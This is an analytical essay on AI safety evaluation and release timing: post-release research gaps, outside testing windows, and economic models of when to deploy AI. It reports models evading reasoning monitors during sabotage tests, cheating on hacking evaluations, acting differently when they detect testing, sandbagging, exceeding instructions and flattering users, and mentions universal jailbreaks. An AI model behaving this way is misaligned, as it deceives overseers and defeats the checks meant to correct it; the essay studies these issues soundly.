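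The best-known figure from this research is that only 4% of company papers deal with what happens after release. It comes from a separate keyword search covering eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and factual accuracy. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4.4%) contained such keywords, compared with 6% of university papers.

But the 1,527 papers are all of the companies' generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's own data therefore don't support the claim in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) that the remaining 96% is safety work that stops before release. After the same adjustment, the companies had 255 safety papers, so if all 67 papers were about safety, the share would be 26%. Strauss and colleagues also report what fraction of the papers in each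 area counted as safety research. If those fractions hold for the companies alone, about 32 of the 67 were safety papers, and the share is roughly 12%.

The keywords are a poor sign of work on released products. Factual accuracy accounts for 24 of the company papers, but researchers can measure a model's errors before release. The keywords would also miss a paper about how people use a chatbot if its abstract contained none of them. For papers on testing and evaluation, Strauss and colleagues instead used two language models to identify those that dealt substantially with matters after release. The resulting shares ranged from 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified, and were similar for companies and universities.

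The gaps in particular areas are more convincing than the overall percentage. Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but on misinformation the adjusted counts were 53 university papers and 8 company papers, more than six to one. The companies had only six papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on the filtering and moderation that companies use daily in their products. Their collection ends in March 2025, a month before the flattering GPT-4o update and also before OpenAI's replays of real conversations, so the gaps may have changed.

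The number of papers is a weak measure of effort because much of the work never becomes a paper. The staff who watch for misuse, block accounts and adjust filters seldom have a reason to write one. The count also excludes system cards, where companies describe many of their tests, and it treats a paper that took a week the same as one that occupied a large team for a year. A company that finds harm in its own product risks lawsuits if it publishes the finding. The small number of papers could therefore mean that companies do little research on released models or that they keep it private, and in either case outsiders can learn little from it.

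### More research on testing, but little time to test

Companies publish a lot of research on testing but give outside testers little time with each new model. The papers mostly concern methods, which researchers can develop between releases and try out on models that are already public. A testing window is the time outsiders have to apply such methods to one new model, and a company that publishes many papers may still give METR only a week.

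Publishing a paper on testing does not delay a release and may improve the product or the company's reputation, whereas giving outsiders an extra week to test can hold up a finished model while a competitor releases its own. Strauss and colleagues suggest that alignment research is popular partly because a model that follows instructions well is easier to sell. Better methods may even shorten the testing period, since a company with automated tests can conclude that it needs less time.

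Developers' own staff can also begin much earlier than outsiders, while the model is still in training. If METR has one week to test a model, OpenAI's employees may have been testing it for much longer. This is a fair defence of short outside windows if the employees are looking for the right things, but a poor one if outside testing is meant to find what they have missed or to check what the company tells the public.

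### What developers disclose about monitoring

A system card published on the day of a release can describe plans for monitoring but not the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, says the company will keep measuring the model's answers in sensitive categories after launch and adjust its safeguards. OpenAI had also added a system that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools, such as a browser or a program. The company had built this system for its own staff's use of the model, where it can alert people who can stop the work.

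OpenAI had listed six changes to the card by the end of September. One corrected the scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly, and another added that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable. The other four concerned definitions, revised tests and new products. None of the six describes a finding from the public's use of Astra.

Readers can learn from such a card how much of a model's use the developer monitors. To judge whether the monitoring works, they would also need to know how often it raises an alarm, how many harms it misses and how long staff take to respond. Developers publish some of this information elsewhere. OpenAI published real rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 when it tested its replay method, and Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on monitoring after launch.

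Even if every developer published a count of alarms, the counts would need careful interpretation. OpenAI reported that Astra set off about half as many alarms for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also found that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Fewer alarms may therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides more. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but METR had warned of the second in June.

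Monitoring can also miss whole groups of users. Strauss and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing private details, covered people who used the company's own app but not businesses that built Claude into their products. Those businesses may add their own instructions and leave out safeguards, so failures in their products can differ from the ones Anthropic sees.

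Strauss and colleagues propose that companies let outsiders check high-risk products by sharing records of their use: logs with private details protected, traces of what the system did, and a description of the model version involved. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They compare this to the rules for banks, which must report suspicious transactions and are protected by law from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. Without similar protection, companies have little reason to volunteer records that show how a product harmed someone, because those records can be used as evidence in court.

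## What more time for testing would find

Outside evaluators often get about a week with a new model, while the standards call for four. Whether three more weeks would help depends on how evaluators use them. More staff or computing power can speed up only some parts of an evaluation, and running the same tests for longer would not reveal some faults.

### The steps of an outside evaluation

Evaluators need access to a model before they can test it, and sometimes they have to wait for political reasons, a delay that more staff would not shorten. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British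 testers until an American review was complete. In October a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

Evaluators also need a safe place to run the model. During a routine hacking test, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of the tests that give models internet access, and it now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Making tests safe takes time, but evaluators don't have to start over for each model.

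Next, the evaluators build tasks. Some tasks measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone develop a chemical weapon. The industry's Frontier Model Forum calls these capability assessments. Other tasks measure how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. If a user asks about the right dose of a drug, someone with medical knowledge has to decide what a good answer is. Anthropic therefore recommends that measurement specialists work with experts such as psychologists and biologists. Their work is slow, but they can do much of it before the new model exists. AISI spent two years building testing tools that it can reuse and others can use too.

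The evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, but also because the instructions were unclear, a tool broke or it used up its allotted computing power. Developers also find elicitation difficult. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically, its elicitation was too poor for it to be confident in the result, thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Several people can try different approaches at once, but each new attempt usually depends on what the last one revealed.

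Running the tests is the easiest step to speed up. In 2024 Newton Cheng, who led Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, clicked a button to launch a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack a simulated target. Within minutes the model was reporting success, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. AISI has also published a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, saving computing power for tests whose results are still uncertain.

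Tests that involve people are much slower. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had experts work with the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5. But none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The exercise also tested only planning and analysis. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded that existing biology tests provide limited evidence about whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, and that researchers probably need trials in which people do the physical work. More computing power wouldn't shorten the time such trials spend waiting for bacteria to grow.

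Somebody has to read the records after the tests, because a score can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer in the test environment may get full marks without having the skill. AISI has released software that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. AI graders can read far more than people can, but Anthropic warns, according to Business Standard, that they may miss harmful information or give higher marks to longer answers or to models from their own developer. An answer that gives dangerous instructions may pass because it includes a warning. Evaluators therefore need experts to grade a sample by hand and see whether the AI grader agrees.

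The evaluators also compare their interpretation with the developer's, since the developer may know that a strange result came from a faulty connection. This comparison can show that more tests are needed. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. But it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely but still recommended more tests.

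Finally, the developer fixes the model and the evaluators test it again, in the cycle Patricia Paskov described to NPR. The second round goes faster because the tasks already exist. The fix can take anywhere from a day, as with GPT-4o's flattery, to the six months Google spent on Gemini's images of people. If the developer retrains the model, the evaluators need to check that the earlier results still hold.

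Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days: 2 for setting up, 5 for building tasks, 4 for elicitation, 3 for running the tests, 3 for reading the records, 1 for talking to the developer and 2 for retesting. Ten times as much computing power would shorten the evaluation by only 2.7 days. Building the tasks beforehand would save 5 days, and software that halved the reading time would save another 1.5. With all three improvements, the evaluation would still take about 11 days, which is more than most outside evaluators are known to have had.

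### Evidence that time matters

One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that concerning capabilities appeared only after two months of testing. Testers with only a week would presumably have missed them. But in 2022 nobody had much experience of testing such a model, and the testers probably spent part of those two months working out how to do it. Testers with today's tools might find the same capabilities much sooner.

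More recently, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Apollo first got access to the model twelve days before the launch, and Anthropic released it without Apollo's assessment. An experienced evaluator could not reach a conclusion either way in that time, though this doesn't show that more time would have revealed a danger.

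A simple formula can be used to estimate which faults extra weeks of testing would reveal. Suppose testers need m weeks on average to find a fault, and have the same chance of finding it each week until they do. Their chance of finding it within t weeks is then 1 − e^(−t/m). If the fault takes eight weeks on average, they have a 12% chance of finding it in one week and a 39% chance in four. If it takes one working day, they will almost certainly find it in the first week. If it takes two years, they have a 4% chance of finding it in four weeks. Going from one week to four helps most with faults that take about two weeks to find, raising the chance from 37% to 84%.

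The formula assumes that testers keep having useful ideas. If they only repeat the same tests, more time won't help them find faults that those tests can't reveal.

Universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards for many kinds of request, have become harder to find. The time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. That still fits easily into a week, but if the trend continues, testers with short windows will more often run out of time before they find one. AISI may have partly offset this with an automated method, published in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

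Computing power can also matter as much as time. When AISI raised the usual limit on how much computing an agent may use, the agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve both changed. A low limit can therefore hide abilities no matter how long testers have.

Evaluators keep developing new tests, as AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the model's release, AISI reported results from what it called a new evaluation. In simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI may have run the tests some time before publishing, and OpenAI may have heard the result earlier, so it is unclear whether a later release would have changed anything. But customers who started using Astra on the first day did not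 have this information.

### What extra weeks would not fix

Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because someone told it to, or to improve its chances of release and reduce monitoring.

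Testers can use extra time to make their tests more realistic, but the benefit may not last. OpenAI observes that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that look deliberate, so a test that seemed real to one generation can look artificial to the next. AISI tried to avoid such clues when it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment. The agent still identified AISI and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

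Such tests can still help to rank models. OpenAI's test of whether agents respect warnings overstated how often its models misbehaved, but the models that behaved better in the test also tended to behave better in real use. It is much harder to conclude from good results that a model has no hidden dangerous tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current evidence doesn't strongly support developers' confidence in their alignment assessments. It points out that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

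The tasks can also become too easy for models. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. Once models can finish a task, evaluators need a harder one to learn how much more they can do. Using too few tasks also makes results imprecise. If a model solves 8 out of 10 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Running the same ten tasks a thousand times doesn't narrow the range, because it shows only how reliably the model solves those ten.

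Harder tests also take more expert work. The exercise with Mythos 5.2 had 32 participants and a task designed to take up to 16 hours, so it may have required about 500 hours of expert work, not counting the grading of reports. A developer that extends the testing window without paying for more of this work may gain little from the extra weeks.

Anthropic's November recommendations deal at length with scores that measure the wrong thing. Many tests count how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on such a test, but it wouldn't support a person in crisis or direct them to anyone who could. A month of testing would make the score more precise, but it would still measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. *What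 we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for a $5 million programme of research grants, sets the same condition.

Single-question tests have a similar weakness. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, then gradually moves toward preparing a romance scam. Each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Failure rates can look much higher than in single-question tests. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with five replies has almost a 10% chance of failing.

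*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. thezvi complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result in the Mythos 5.2 exercise would have counted as crossing its next threshold for biological risk. If a developer hasn't decided beforehand which results would stop a release, longer testing may produce more numbers without changing the decision.

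### Earlier access, deeper access and prepared tests

Many of these problems are better solved by measures that need not delay the release. A developer can give evaluators an unfinished model so that they can start on elicitation during training. Deeper access can help them understand puzzling results, and preparing tasks in advance lets them spend their time on whatever is new about the model.

Developers have begun to move in this direction. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR the kind of access an employee has, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before it goes to outsiders. It tightened this system after the attack on Hugging Face.

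Also in October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. AISI intends to develop these practices with industry and others, so a developer that postponed a release by a month would not yet have a finished set of methods to adopt.

One weakness of early testing is that the model may change before release. thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. If evaluators are satisfied with a stronger model, they have less to fear from a weaker one. But if the model gains abilities after the test, their conclusion may no longer apply. Evaluators also can't test the final safeguards until the developer has built them.

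Tests that evaluators prepare in advance can go out of date. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen them before. Anthropic recommends new and varied test material, so evaluators have to redo part of their work for each generation of models.

Deeper access doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or the developer gives their findings little weight. Apollo proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Two years earlier, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told Mint that without hard constraints, companies in a race can easily persuade themselves to cut tests "a little bit short".

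The case for earlier and deeper access is strong, but the developer still needs to be willing to postpone the launch if evaluators find something serious in the final version. Better examination can itself delay a release. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its model releases.

### Which harms longer testing would catch

Longer testing is likely to reveal dangerous abilities that evaluators already know to look for, such as breaking into computer networks. Evaluators mostly lack the hours and computing power to draw these abilities out. Longer testing is also likely to reveal jailbreaks that take skilled people days to find, and conversations that turn harmful after several messages. Even a short test would have caught Grok's undressing of people in photographs and the problems with Gemini's historical images.

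More time is less certain to expose agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub when its task gave it a reason to, and testers would have had to think of a similar situation to find this behavior. It is also uncertain whether more time would expose flattery. OpenAI's testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o but had no test for flattery, though evaluators could have built one in a few weeks if they had taken the problem seriously. If a model hides its abilities or behaves well only when it suspects a test, more time helps only if testers use it to find a better method. Physical trials could show whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, but they may take longer than any testing window proposed so far.

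Some harms appear only when people use a model. Testers are unlikely to think of every way millions of people will use it, as OpenAI learned when customers used GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products. Testers also can't observe before release how public information changes when many publishers automate their writing, or how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely person.

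## Economic models of when to release

If some harms appear only in use, a society that waits until it is certain a system is safe may wait forever. But if it releases the system early, people suffer any harm until somebody notices. Since 2023 a few economists have modeled this trade-off to work out when release is the better choice. Their models deal with adoption, meaning how widely people use AI, and usually assume a planner who controls adoption for the good of society. The economists' conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how the planner learns of the risks.

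### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans presents a simple model that favours early release. In each of two periods, a planner chooses what share of the possible use of AI to allow. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. If the system is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that the system is harmful with probability μ, and multiplies second-period benefits and damage by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1.

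The planner learns whether the system is harmful only from its use. If the system is harmful and the planner allows a share x of the possible use in the first period, the planner discovers the harm with probability x. If the planner discovers no harm, the estimated probability that the system is harmful falls from μ to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

The numbers that follow come from putting b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9 into Gans's payoffs; they are not his own. If the planner has no way to learn, a unit of use is worth b − μd = 1 − 4μ on average, so the planner should release the system if μ is below 0.25 and withhold it otherwise.

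Now suppose that the planner can learn from use and can withdraw the system. Full release yields b − μd in the first period, after which the planner knows the truth. With probability 1 − μ the system is safe and yields b again. Otherwise the planner withdraws it and the second period yields nothing. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

and it is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/4.9 or about 0.39. At μ = 0.3 the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so immediate release is worth 0.43. It pays to release a system that does more harm than good on average, simply to find out which kind it is.

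The January 2024 review copy has d − δb instead of d + δb in this threshold, which would raise it to 0.61 in the example. That doesn't follow from the paper's own payoff, since full release at μ = 0.61 would lose about 1.1. The published version (Gans 2025, in Economic Policy) may correct the error.

At μ = 0.3, allowing less than about 22% of the possible use brings a loss and reveals too little to justify it, because the risk stays above 0.25 even if no harm comes to light. Beyond that point, each extra unit of use brings more benefit than harm, so the best choice is always full release or none. This result assumes that the chance of discovery equals the share of use, which is wrong for common faults such as Gemini's historical images, which a small fraction of its users would have been enough to expose. The assumption is more plausible for harms that appear only with many users, and Gans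 gives schools as an example. Generative AI may make students' work harder to assess and so discourage them, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory can measure the direct effect but not how teachers and students adapt.

### Irreversible release

Gans also considers a planner who can never reduce use below its first-period level. If the harm comes to light, the planner is stuck with the share x and loses d − b on each unit again. If it doesn't, the planner extends the system to everyone. The expected total is

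(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first term is what the planner would expect without learning anything. The second is the value of learning, which is greatest at x = 1/2 and zero at both ends. With no use the planner learns nothing, and with full use the planner learns everything but can't act on it.

The best share is therefore 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)), provided this is between 0 and 1 and the total is positive. At μ = 0.2, the best share is about 69%, which yields 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full release. If μ is below about 0.15, the planner should release to everyone.

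A planner slightly more pessimistic than μ = 0.25 should allow some use in order to learn from it, about 45% at μ = 0.27. At around μ = 0.286, the expected total turns negative and the best share drops from about 41% to zero. At μ = 0.3, a planner who can't undo the release should therefore release nothing, while one who can should release to everyone. The review copy also has errors here. It puts the upper cut-off at about 0.33, where releasing nothing would already be better, and its formula for the share gives 94% at μ = 0.2.

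Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for a newspaper audience, is more cautious than his reversible case suggests. He recommended small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and institutional changes that would make AI adoption easier to reverse.

### Testing during a delay

The planner might instead hold the system back for one period and test it, which Gans calls "lab learning". Suppose the tests find the harm, if there is one, with probability λ, and the planner releases the system if they find nothing. Delaying is worth δ(b − μd + μλ(d − b)), which is −0.18 + 0.81λ at μ = 0.3. This exceeds the 0.43 from immediate reversible release when λ is above about 0.75.

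The table uses the same numbers, with tests that find 90% of harms. A zero means the planner does best by withholding the system.

| Chance of harm (μ) | Release without learning | Reversible release | Irreversible release (best share) | One-period delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.14 (100%) | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.43 (69%) | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

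If release is reversible and μ is below 0.25, even perfect tests don't justify the delay, because people lose more by going without the system than they gain from the tests. Above 0.25, good enough tests do justify it. The share of harms they need to find falls as harm becomes more likely, to about 47% at μ = 0.39. Above 0.39, the planner would withhold the system if there were no tests, and the share they must find before a clean result justifies release rises again, to about 78% at μ = 0.6. If release is irreversible, testing becomes worthwhile at a much lower μ. At μ = 0.2, delay beats the best partial release once λ exceeds about 0.47.

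If λ is near zero, a pause only postpones the same gamble. The main point of *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, is that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it. Amodei made much the same criticism of the pause proposed in 2023.

Gans assumes that a test takes as long as the public needs to discover the harm. To let these times differ in the example, suppose the system will be in use for a long time, tests take t weeks, and the public needs u weeks to discover the harm and have it stopped. At μ = 0.3, and ignoring discounting, a delay forgoes an expected benefit of 0.7t, because the system is probably safe and people go without it. The delay also prevents an expected loss of 0.9λu, because a harmful system causes a loss of 3 a week for u weeks. Delay is therefore better if λ is greater than about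 0.78t/u.

Four weeks of testing is not worthwhile, even if the tests are perfect, when the public would expose the fault and have it fixed within one week, as with GPT-4o's flattery. If the public would need eight weeks, tests that catch 39% of such harms are worthwhile. Severity matters just as much. If a harmful system causes losses of 30 a week instead of 3, four weeks of testing is worthwhile even for a harm that would last only one week, as long as the tests catch about 31% of cases.

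Gans points out that society can also prepare for harm, such as by investing in cybersecurity or in ways to authenticate old records. In the example, reducing d from 4 to 3 raises the threshold for reversible release from 0.39 to 0.49. Preparation also makes discovering harm less valuable, because less damage is left to avoid, so a well-prepared society has less reason to hurry a release in order to learn from it.

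### Knowledge that comes with time

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reach a much more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur at some unknown date, after which the new technology does damage wherever people use it, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come, at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does.

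Early adoption therefore raises output but reveals nothing about the risk. The planner should begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as the risk falls. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back to the old one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption partly because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and partly because most of the benefit lies far in the future when growth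 is high, so a short delay gives up little of it. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress calls for faster adoption instead.

These delays are long largely because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year, so society loses nothing by waiting at first. Under their formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case and about 9 in the faster one. People who already find AI useful have a reason to start sooner. The figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration of the mechanism, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

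They defend the idea of learning without use by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. This is reasonable for hacking, which evaluators can test for, but much less so for the effects of a chatbot on lonely people. In their conclusion they concede that early adoption may teach society about misuse, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. They disagree with Gans mainly about which kind of harm is typical.

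In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, because the most harmful uses can be the most profitable, as when disinformation brings money to a social media platform. A tax on each sector could correct this if the regulator knew the damage in each one. A simpler rule would let the less dangerous sectors choose freely and make the others wait until a set date.

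### A trial before the decision

A third model, from the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; not yet peer reviewed), allows for a trial with a limited number of users. A trial with n users yields information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer. Because α is less than 1, each additional user raises this probability by less than the one before. Some trial is therefore always worthwhile when the risk is too high for immediate release, whereas in Gans's reversible case a small trial can be worthless.

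The difference is large in the worked example. If giving access to a tenth of the public is certain to reveal the harm, such a trial is worth 0.61 at μ = 0.3, compared with 0.43 for full release and 0.63 for a perfect test that exposes nobody. For failures that show up in individual conversations, this assumption is closer to the truth than Gans's, because giving access to one user in a hundred can reveal quite rare failures.

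Without outside intervention, a developer releases too readily and runs trials that are too large, because it ignores most of the harm to other people and tends to be optimistic. The problem is worse when users don't recognise harm to themselves. They then pay full price for a product that is bad for them, so a developer that watches only its sales gets no warning. The users who approved of the flattering GPT-4o behaved this way.

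Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but it can fail if they disagree. For example, the regulator might believe there is a 30% chance of damage of 4 per unit of use, while the developer puts the chance at 5%. If the developer must pay for any damage that occurs, the regulator expects it to pay 1.2 per unit, but the developer expects to pay only 0.2. With a benefit of 1 per unit, the developer goes ahead with a release that the regulator expects to do more harm than good.

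The regulator could charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage. That would correct the later decision to release or withdraw if the developer bore none of the harm, but it wouldn't produce a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to clear its product, so it values the trial too highly and would make it too large without a higher tax. The right tax depends on what the developer believes, which only the developer knows. If optimists pay more, every developer has a reason to claim to be worried. A single rate would make some trials too large and others too small.

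Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule in two stages. The regulator first permits either full release or a trial up to a set size. After a trial, it either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer thinks, because no developer can exceed the limit. The rule also works when a developer is too poor to pay for a disaster. A tax on actual damage fails in that case, even if everyone agrees about the risk. Financial regulators already do something similar. More than 50 have followed Britain's example since 2015 and let firms test new products on limited numbers of customers.

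A weakness of the proof is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, and in the part about private beliefs they assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the regulator is wrong and the developer is right, the rule keeps a useful product off the market and still counts as optimal. The regulator also has to choose the size of the trial and interpret its results. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update on a small group of users gave misleadingly favorable results, and a regulator looking at the same ratings would probably have approved the update.

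They also cover irreversible release only very briefly, as a case in which the future has no weight, so the regulator makes a single decision and has no use for a trial. But the 69% in the worked example shows that even a permanent partial release can be valuable, because it leaves the rest of the public unexposed while the planner learns.

### Whether silence is good news

In Gans's model, full use of a harmful system always reveals the harm within one period, so a planner who sees no harm by then can be sure that there is none. In practice, a lack of reported harm is less reassuring, because a deluded user or a successful spammer has no reason to complain.

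Suppose that full use exposes the harm only with probability s. At μ = 0.3, immediate release is then worth −0.38 + 0.81s, which is positive only if s is above about 0.47. If s is 0.1, a period in which the whole public uses the system and no harm is exposed lowers the planner's estimate of the probability of harm only from 30% to about 28%.

The comparison with testing also changes. At μ = 0.3, release is better than a delay of one period only if public use is about 25 percentage points more likely than testing to reveal the harm, because learning from use exposes the public to that harm. A difference that large is plausible for unexpected uses of a new product but implausible for help with known kinds of cyberattack, which testers can try themselves.

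Gans also assumes that bad news is always true. In practice, a surge of complaints may come from users who dislike a product change, and a planner who reacts to every surge will withdraw some safe systems. Good monitoring makes releasing a system in order to learn from it more attractive, because it catches more harms and raises fewer false alarms.

### Harm that society does not survive

In the reversible case, a planner who discovers the harm withdraws the system and starts the second period with no further loss, so it can be worth accepting some damage in the first period to learn whether the system is dangerous. But if the harm kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people, full use would still reveal the danger with certainty, but the knowledge would be worthless because nobody could then withdraw the system.

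The calculation is different for such a harm. Let D be the value of everything that would be lost. Ignoring discounting, delaying release by one period for testing is worthwhile whenever μλD is greater than (1 − μ)b, the expected benefit forgone during the delay. Suppose that D is a million times one period's benefit, the chance of the harm is one in a thousand, and the tests have a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding it. The expected loss avoided is then about ten times the expected benefit forgone, so even tests that usually miss the harm can justify a delay.

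The same arithmetic justifies further delays as long as each new round of tests has a small chance of finding something. With a large enough D, it would rule out nearly every release. Nobody can measure D or a μ of one in a thousand, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the values people choose for them. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the economist Chad Jones, who found that the case for using AI despite a risk of extinction depends heavily on how averse people are to risk. Acemoglu and Lensman's own planner, like Gans's, is risk-neutral.

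Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he associates catastrophe with future AI that is more general than today's. He doesn't claim to settle whether to release a system that might cause a catastrophe. His model is therefore a poor argument for releasing one, and it is unfair to criticise him as if he had recommended it.

Supporters of iterative deployment can answer that weaker systems may first cause smaller harms of the same kind, which society can learn from. Those lessons help only if the small harms have the same causes as the large one. The argument fails if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

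All three papers also assume that a system does no harm until people outside the developer use it, which was not true of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

### Competing developers

No firm in these models faces a competitor's release. Gans acknowledges that he describes what a single planner should aim for and leaves out firms. Guerreiro and colleagues model a monopoly developer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, each firm is the only one in its sector.

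A rival can make immediate release the better choice even for a developer that would have to pay for all the damage it caused. At μ = 0.3, a delay with perfect tests is worth 0.63 and immediate release 0.43. The developer does better to release at once if, by waiting, it would lose more than about 32% of its second-period gain because customers have moved to a rival. Real developers pay for only part of the damage, so a smaller loss of customers would be enough to make them release at once.

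Competition can also delay release. A developer that lets a rival go first can see what goes wrong and avoid the same mistake without having harmed anyone. Gans makes this point about countries, which can learn from one another's AI policies. When everyone can learn from whoever goes first, too few choose to go first. Whether competition speeds up or delays release overall depends on how much a developer loses by being late. The leading AI companies' haste suggests that they fear being late more than they value learning from a rival's experience.

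A regulator could remove the pressure by making every developer wait, but only within its own country. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which surveys research on preventing AI from causing human extinction, suggests that teams would have less incentive to enter unsafe races if different parties collaborated in overseeing AI systems. None of the three economic models includes such an arrangement, so a government can't use them to estimate how much it would gain by acting alone.

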